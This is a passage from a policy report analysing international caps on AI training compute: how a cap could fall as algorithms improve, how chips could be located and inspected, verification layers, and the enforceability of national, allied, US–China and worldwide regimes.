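| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | pre-training, extrapolated to larger models | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | pre-training | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | mostly pre-training | 4.6 × 10^22 |
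| Epoch AI | 10 | all training | 10^22 |
| Scher | 20 | catching up with existing models | 1.3 × 10^21 |

After three years, caps based on the lowest and highest estimates would differ by a factor of about 2,000. Negotiators who agreed on a starting cap could therefore still disagree widely about how far to lower it.

An index could instead set the cap at a fixed multiple of the largest training run so far, such as twice its compute. Each new record would raise the cap, so the rule would limit how fast the largest runs could grow. If the cap started below the largest existing run, however, nobody could legally set a new record, and the cap would never move.

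A fixed timetable is simpler. A treaty might cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year, regardless of algorithmic progress. Developers could plan around it and nobody would have to measure efficiency, but the cap would effectively loosen if algorithms improved faster than the negotiators expected. If the cap fell threefold a year while efficiency rose tenfold, the largest legal run after three years would achieve as much as a run about 37 times the original cap would with today's algorithms.

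No existing law adjusts its compute threshold automatically. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP reporting threshold to reflect the state of the art, citing algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Those reasons suggest lowering the threshold so that it tracks a constant level of capability. There is also pressure to raise it. Kumar and Manning point out that a static threshold catches more models every year, at an accelerating rate, which could overwhelm regulators and burden developers of less risky models. Raising the threshold would keep it closer to the frontier.

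California's SB 53 sets a schedule for reviewing its compute threshold but not for changing it. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", and the legislature then decides. Because the law targets frontier developers, these reviews will probably keep the threshold near the frontier.

MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to holding capability constant. It has no formula for adjusting its compute thresholds, but MIRI says they can change as needed, and their purpose is to keep new models below a dangerous level of capability.

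### Who decides, and on what evidence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council in charge, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the treaty can adapt quickly. But two rivals can still deadlock, and under a fixed cap a deadlock favours whoever wants looser rules. A cap that fell on schedule unless both governments voted to stop it would avoid this problem.

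Al Ramiah and colleagues would let regulators revise the threshold quickly, using capability tests as evidence, though they do not trust such tests to trigger a pause directly. A treaty body could repeat the simple method every year by finding the least compute that any developer had used to match a set of reference models. Developers would have to declare supervised runs, so the body would have better data than today's researchers, who often have to guess how much compute a company used.

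The body would need to smooth the results. At one capability level in Scher's data, the required compute fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year. A formula that used this figure would cut a cap of 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^20 in a year. Taking the median rate across many capability levels and limiting the size of each change to the cap would prevent such jumps.

The counting rules also affect how fast the cap should fall. If the count leaves out the compute used for the larger model behind a distilled one, the distilled model seems extraordinarily efficient. Epoch AI notes that many estimates of progress include gains of this kind. A treaty that counts the larger model's compute should measure r the same way, or the cap will fall too fast. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends regularly updating both thresholds and accounting standards, and revising them together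 would be sensible.

Lowering the cap also puts some existing models over the limit, even though they were legal when they were trained. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^25, and three years later the cap is 3.7 × 10^23. The treaty could require the company to delete the model, but Barnett considers verified deletion an unsolved problem. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

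An indexed cap would probably need to extend MIRI's exemption for pre-treaty models to models trained legally under earlier, higher caps. Their owners would have an advantage that no newcomer could legally match. They could also use the older models to train efficient small ones, which would increase r. The treaty would also need to say which cap applies to a run already under way. At r = 10, the cap would fall by almost half during a 100-day run, so the fairest choice is the cap in force when the run began.

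### When a falling cap becomes too low to enforce

Lowering the cap as algorithms improve keeps the danger constant, but it makes violations harder to find because a smaller cluster can exceed the cap. Scher and Thiergart add that the price of the same computing power falls by a factor of about 1.3 each year. An enforcer therefore has to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, or start by monitoring far more clusters than it needs to at first.

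Satellite images alone cannot enforce a cap below about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, because a site just small enough to escape notice could perform that much computation in a year. If a cap starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls threefold a year, it reaches that limit in about 22 months. At tenfold a year it takes 11 months, and at Patel and Han's rate about four and a half years.

These dates assume that the detection limit stays constant, but the denser chips projected for Google's Omaha data centre imply that it will rise by about 75 per cent a year. At that rate, a cap that falls threefold a year would meet the limit after about 15 months, and one that falls tenfold a year would meet it after about nine.

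The table shows what happens as the cap keeps falling. It assumes 40 per cent utilisation and a constant price of $25,000 per H100.

| Cap | Years to fall from 10^27 at threefold a year | At tenfold a year | H100-equivalents that reach the cap in 100 days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 | 1 | 29,000 | $725 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 | 2 | 2,900 | $72 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 | 3 | 290 | $7 million |
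| 10^23 FLOP | 8.4 | 4 | 29 | $720,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10.5 | 5 | 3 | $72,000 |

As the cap falls, it affects large companies first, then smaller businesses and university laboratories, and finally individuals. If it fell tenfold a year, even the highest proposed cap would reach MIRI's level in three years.

There would be less room to lower MIRI's own limits. A cluster of 16 H100s, the threshold for registration, would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the cap fell to 10^23, the same cluster could reach it in six months, so governments would have to register smaller clusters. The threshold for supervision would also have to fall, and would then cover the hobbyists MIRI wanted to spare.

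A consumer gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed could perform about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. If MIRI's cap fell tenfold a year, it would reach that level in about three years; a threefold annual fall would take about six. Barnett says that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

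Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail well before then. They also expect enforcement in general to cost more as more people own enough hardware to break the cap. The pace of efficiency gains therefore determines how long today's enforcement methods remain useful.

### Restricting research on algorithms

MIRI proposes slowing the research that makes the cap obsolete. Its treaty would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on distributed training. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI development for more than a few months.

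If restrictions reduced the yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to twofold, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would take about three years to fall to the limit of satellite detection, instead of 11 months. Nobody knows whether restrictions could achieve that, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research.

A compute cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if most gains appear only at large scale, limits on compute would make improvements harder both to discover and to use. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which estimated the compute needed to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, suggests otherwise. Half would still have been possible with only eight H100s, half the size of the smallest cluster that would have to be registered under MIRI's treaty.

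The two findings are compatible because Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by importance. A cap could leave researchers free to discover most improvements while preventing the few that matter most. But a government that wants a cap to last for many years would take a considerable risk by assuming that it will prevent those few.

MIRI would enforce the restrictions partly by limiting supervised training runs to a list of approved techniques. The list would contain only algorithms from before the treaty, and inspectors could check the developer's code against it. This is easier than policing research, but it would not cover smaller or hidden runs. MIRI acknowledges that its plan gambles on 10^24 FLOP being too little to train a superintelligence with pre-treaty methods, and on 10^22 FLOP being too little even with methods from illegal research.

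To find illegal research, governments would interview researchers regularly and protect whistleblowers. Because few people can advance the frontier, Barnett thinks others might notice if a secret programme recruited several of them. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states could hide projects in classified laboratories. Proving that no such project exists is even harder than proving that a country has no hidden data centre, since research on eight chips could take place in an ordinary office.

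If Patel and Han are right that better data has contributed more than better model design, restrictions would also have to cover the filtering and production of training text. This would add to the difficulty, because many companies do this work and much of it is ordinary engineering. Interviews with a few hundred leading algorithm researchers would miss most of it.

Restrictions would also limit scientific freedom. MIRI wants them to be narrow, but a method that reduces the compute needed to train one language model usually helps with others, including harmless ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would mean giving up some beneficial AI capabilities and would create some risk of authoritarianism. The closest American precedent is the law on nuclear weapons, which treats design information as secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 the government used that law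 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Algorithms would probably be harder to keep secret, because thousands of people already work with them and publish their results.

AI systems that can do research are the greatest threat to this plan, because interviews and employment records don't cover them. Companies already report that AI speeds up their research, and MIRI notes that OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A cap on training does not limit how many copies of an existing model can work on better algorithms.

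In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether such research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Sustained acceleration would require AI to take over research tasks fast enough, and each unit of compute to yield enough additional research. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. The result depended mainly on how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

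A cap might reduce these chances, because Tadepalli's model doesn't include a bottleneck in training compute. Epoch AI considers such a bottleneck a good reason to doubt that progress would accelerate dramatically, though better data might partly overcome it. MIRI's list of approved algorithms would also still work at supervised sites, whether a person or an AI invented a new method.

Outside those sites, governments would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Barnett expects monitoring use to be much harder, because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few.

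## Can a cap bind before chip-level mechanisms are deployed?

A government that wanted to cap training today would have to do it with chips that cannot reliably report or limit what they compute. Sceptics conclude that it should wait. Their argument has four steps:

1. A cap restrains a company or a government only if it expects to be caught in time.
2. To catch it in time, the enforcer must know where enough of the chips are and what they are doing.
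3. Without functions built into the chips, the enforcer cannot know either of these things well enough.
4. Caps must therefore wait until those functions are in place.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes a common argument in debates about a US–Chinese slowdown. It holds that an agreement might have to wait for years of research, because neither country would accept monitoring that leaked its secrets, and monitoring that protects secrets is not yet secure against a hostile state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* offers some technical support for this argument. Most of the mechanisms it rates as highly feasible allow only monitoring or administrative enforcement, and the ones that treaties need most, such as on-chip metering and hardware off-switches, are still in research and development.

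### How likely does detection have to be?

Many laws work without near-certain detection. Most companies pay their taxes, for instance, although auditors examine only a small share of returns. A company that weighs up the odds will obey a cap if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of being caught, L the loss if it is caught and G the gain if it is not. If the loss equals the gain, the chance of being caught has to exceed 50 per cent. If the loss is four times the gain, 20 per cent is enough.

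A government can impose very large losses on domestic companies that violate a cap by imprisoning executives, seizing clusters and confiscating the model. The risk of late detection also deters companies more than states, because a company usually has to sell access to a model to profit from it, and doing so can expose the violation months later. MIRI notes that some verification tools designed for treaties would be excessive at home, since domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require American companies to slow frontier development with "essentially no further preparation". The sceptics' first step is therefore too strong for a domestic cap, although a rare violation discovered late could still leave a dangerous model in existence.

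The first step is much more convincing between rival states. Nobody can imprison a foreign government, and it may value a military lead more than it fears sanctions. States that obey the cap also need reassurance. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

Deterrence and reassurance can require different levels of detection. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that China is running a forbidden project, and their monitoring would detect such a project 70 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that a project exists falls to about 7 per cent. If their monitoring would detect a project 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The weaker system might be enough to deter China, but a 7 per cent chance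 of falling behind a secret project may be more than American officials would accept.

### Does the enforcer have to know what the chips are doing?

According to Lifland, nearly any limit on AI development short of switching chips off needs verified accounts of compute. Auditors can fail by believing a false account of the chips they know about or by missing other chips entirely.

Switching chips off is an important exception, because the enforcer then only needs to know where the chips are and that they have no power.

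How many chips count as "enough" depends on the cap. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, imagine a foolproof system that covers 80 per cent of a country's AI hardware, and say that politics would determine whether the remaining 20 per cent mattered. Under a cap, that would depend largely on how many chips the 20 per cent contained. If China has about 10 per cent of the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, the unverified 20 per cent would be one million, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

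Inspectors can also learn what chips are doing from the people who use them. Under a proposal in AI Frontiers for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information for their own use. The inspectors could also question employees and examine the jobs that used the most compute. To find projects outside the known companies, the proposal relies on chip makers' production and sales records, supplemented by satellite images and electricity data.

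One objection is that each country would expose its trade secrets to its rival. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal these secrets anyway, through cyberattacks or by bribing insiders. That may not reassure governments, since an inspector with full access could get nearly all of a company's secrets, while a thief gets only some.

### MIRI's plan for finding and gathering the chips

The most detailed proposal for enforcing a cap without new chips is the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which limits training to 10^24 FLOP. They argue that gathering chips into monitored sites is the only feasible option today, short of destroying them. Their plan starts with the largest clusters, which could break the cap soonest and are the easiest to find.

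| Deadline | Clusters located (H100-equivalents) | What the authorities do | How hard Scher and colleagues think it is to find the smallest of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | above 10,000 | send staff to the big data centres so that nobody removes chips; require owners to report every cluster above 16 | probably fairly easy |
| Day 10 | above 1,000 | trace sales, interview builders and maintenance staff, inspect suspicious sites | unclear |
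| Day 100 | above 100 | move clusters below 1,000 into monitored sites, with foreign inspectors watching large transfers | approaching "quite difficult" |
| Year 2 | above 16 | search for the remaining small clusters at home and for secret state projects abroad | challenging |

Before the treaty took effect, governments would track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and prepare sites to receive chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and keep their present owners. Chips from small clusters would move to the prepared sites, where their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

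Gathering the chips into large data centres would also keep the number of inspectors manageable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. If the United States and China each placed two at every data centre of 10 megawatts or more, they would need 1,340 to 5,300 inspectors, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's count of such sites. Doing the same at every data centre above 0.1 megawatts would take 40,000 to 120,000.

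The draft requires operators to switch chips off wherever the treaty's technical body decides it cannot verify their use, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This lets the plan start before better tools exist, but it could be extremely expensive. If about 40 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide, switching them all off would waste roughly $1.2 billion of computing a day at the prices Clark uses for training runs. Scher and colleagues expect most large sites to keep running existing models under supervision, so the cost would depend on how much the technical body trusted the inspectors and meters. As drafted, the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so either government could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips if it were suspected of cheating. Its rival would then have to respond with sanctions or something more drastic.

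Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. If the US government forced owners to give up their chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate them.

Several steps have never been tried. No country has carried out a full census of its AI chips, and the plan allows ten days to find clusters of a size that Scher and colleagues are unsure anyone can find reliably. Rival states have never placed resident inspectors in each other's AI data centres. By the standards in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, no known prototype can yet guarantee that a site which claims only to serve users is not also training a model. The nearest precedents are smaller or simpler. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700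 declared nuclear facilities, and inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty, but new software can change what a data centre is used for, which is not true of a missile.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no political will for such a treaty. The public mood may be more favourable now. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in May to begin government talks on AI safety. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement. It also expects disputes over access, verification and relative advantage.

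### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to find out how states could verify rules on large-scale AI. They divide the problem into four tasks for inspectors: confirming that declared models were trained as claimed, checking that these models, their data and their code follow the rules, accounting for all computing at known data centres, and establishing that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

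Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. They believe each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | the chip keeps trustworthy records of its work for confidential analysis | the clearest view of what a chip does | serious security problems, including suppliers that a rival does not trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
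| Network taps | devices vetted by both sides copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | can be added to existing chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, and a secure cluster repeats some of the declared work | can be added to existing chips | unsolved technical problems, and many sensors to make and install |
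| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations confidentially | simple and ready to use | depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | simple, with precedents | accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | may need no cooperation from the other state | more adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

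Satellite images and public information can supplement the layers, but Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

The three layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The three technical layers can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers still have to develop openly vetted security designs for the chips and persuade manufacturers to adopt them. They also need a way to use network taps to show that a cluster did only the work its operator declared. The sensors require better tests for faked work and better estimates of how much power a given job should use. Baker and colleagues also call for dedicated funding, pilot projects, and teams that try to defeat each proposal.

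Part of this work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. Other tools would still have to determine from that record whether the cluster's workloads complied with a treaty.

These findings partly support the third step of the sceptics' argument. Today's technical tools could not withstand a determined state, but the people-based layers can be used before those tools improve. The study also covers only rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months. A violator could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP with about 290 H100-equivalents in 100 days, so even a complete set of layers might not be designed to detect a violation that small.

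### How long the missing tools might take

Harack and colleagues compared several kinds of international AI agreement. They judge that states could verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project today, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute, such as a training cap.

Harack and colleagues deliberately base their estimate on pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. A cap of 10^27 FLOP on civilian companies would be an easier case.

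They give a different preparation time for each type of tool:

- Off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install.
- New functions inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers have to design them and replace a meaningful share of existing hardware.
- Schemes based on staff and inspectors could start comparatively quickly, but Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement rest on them alone.

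The estimate for off-chip devices looks optimistic for a complete system. Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing their network-based design at scale. Both of their designs also need a neutral data centre that the rival states build and guard together. Each country's equipment would produce short codes that commit the country to a particular record of its computing without revealing the contents. Software in the neutral data centre could then check that the full record matched the codes and that the computing followed the rules, without showing the record to either government.

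One of the designs uses security features already in recent chips such as the H100, and the other adds new hardware to the network without changing the chips. So even if a cap between rival states requires better tools, it may not require a new generation of chips. Wasil and colleagues likewise found that only one of their three groups of verification methods depends on agreements about advanced hardware. Of the other two, one relies on what a state can observe by itself and the other on access for inspectors.

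Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious about timing in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), a paper with both American and Chinese contributors. They say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and contact with officials and industry.

### Four regimes compared

Whether a cap can bind now depends on who has to obey it and how high the limit is. The table compares four possibilities. The national and allied caps are also set at 10^27 FLOP.

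| Regime | Existing tools it could rely on | What is missing | Who could most easily cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cap on a few companies | declarations, audits, cloud records, whistleblower rewards, criminal penalties | a law that prohibits the runs, and enough trained auditors | a secret laboratory run by the government itself |
| Cap among allies | the same tools, plus shared sales and customs records and control of chip supplies | a common way to count compute, and rights to inspect across borders | a company using chips in a country with weak enforcement |
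| US–China cap at 10^27 FLOP | satellites, foreign sales records, intelligence, inspectors if admitted | access to each other's data centres and chip factories, and meters tested against a hostile state | either government |
| Worldwide cap at 10^24 FLOP | sales records, inspections, switching off large sites | a reliable way to find a few hundred chips anywhere in the world | governments, companies and small private groups |

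The national cap is the only one that existing tools could enforce reasonably well. Its main weakness is that it does not bind foreign developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This effect may lengthen the six months, but nobody has measured by how much.

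Allies could cover far more of the world's computing, since they hold most of the chips and control the essential suppliers. But China would remain free to train above 10^27 FLOP, and its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents could reach that total in about six days. An allied cap would therefore be more useful as a step towards a wider agreement than on its own. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

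Whether a US–China cap could bind before chip-level mechanisms are deployed depends on how many chips a government could hide. If China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, as the AI Futures Project estimates, it would have between 50,000 and 700,000 hidden H100-equivalents today. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 would take about 19 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, while 700,000 would take about six weeks. If governments need 180 days to find and stop a violation, they could stop the slower run but not the faster one. For the cap to hold, inspectors and sales records would have to limit hidden capacity to about 0.3 per cent of the world's AI compute.

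Existing tools cannot strictly enforce a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, because the chips needed to exceed it cost about $7 million and fit in an ordinary building. MIRI could reply that its cap does not need to stop every violation. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, to leave a safety margin. If the real danger began at 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could miss a cluster of 290 H100-equivalents as long as they found one of 29,000. This is a good defence of a low cap, but the margin would shrink as algorithms improved. A hundredfold margin would last two years if algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold per year, and about four if it rose threefold. The margin may also not exist, since nobody knows where the danger begins.

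### Introducing the cap before the tools

Even if existing tools are too weak, caps may not have to wait for better ones. The sceptics' conclusion assumes that the tools will arrive without a cap, but companies have little reason to install sensors and admit inspectors when no rule requires it. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable.

An early cap could create demand for chip-level mechanisms. Scher and colleagues estimate that chip functions that could withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years, if governments were already tracking those chips. Gathering the chips first would therefore speed up deployment of the mechanisms that sceptics want to wait for. According to AI Frontiers, whole-lab inspection would also give the two countries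 years to develop better verification.

Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and both said they would respect the limit from 1976. They then argued for years about whether seismographs could measure the size of tests accurately, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The treaty entered into force in 1990, after joint measurement experiments in 1988 and a new verification protocol. The limit was therefore in place 14 years before the agreed means of checking it. However, both countries already had large arsenals, so a test slightly over the limit could not change the balance between them, whereas a secret training run might.

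Waiting also makes enforcement harder. Every year adds millions of chips that an enforcer would later have to trace. Scher and colleagues believe that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but may appear as governments come to see AI as a strategic asset. If someone trains a dangerous model in the meantime, governments will also have to police its use, which is harder than policing training.

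The most serious objection to an early cap is that it could handicap only those who comply. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, a state that ignored a 10^27 FLOP cap for two years could train with 16 times as much compute as a state that obeyed it. Baker and colleagues suggest that this fear already affects policy, since lawmakers in the United States and China seem to have backed away from stricter AI rules to avoid falling behind.

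MIRI's draft treaty may make the problem worse. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable all its large clusters during that time. The rule is meant to stop a country from building up chips under the treaty and then racing ahead, but it would also keep an honest state from simply resuming training if it discovered its rival was cheating. That state could still take direct action against the forbidden project, which the draft allows as a last resort.

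Governments could reduce the risk by starting with a high cap on their own companies and making each further restriction depend on the other side's. They could lower the cap, or extend it to more countries, only after inspectors had passed agreed tests, such as finding a cluster that one side had hidden for the exercise. If the inspectors failed a test, the cap would stay where it was or lapse.

A temporary cap could also cause problems after it ends. Lifland warns that delaying training runs without slowing research on algorithms creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has yet used at full scale. If a cap lapsed after two years, the next models could improve abruptly, just when the two governments had lost confidence in each other.
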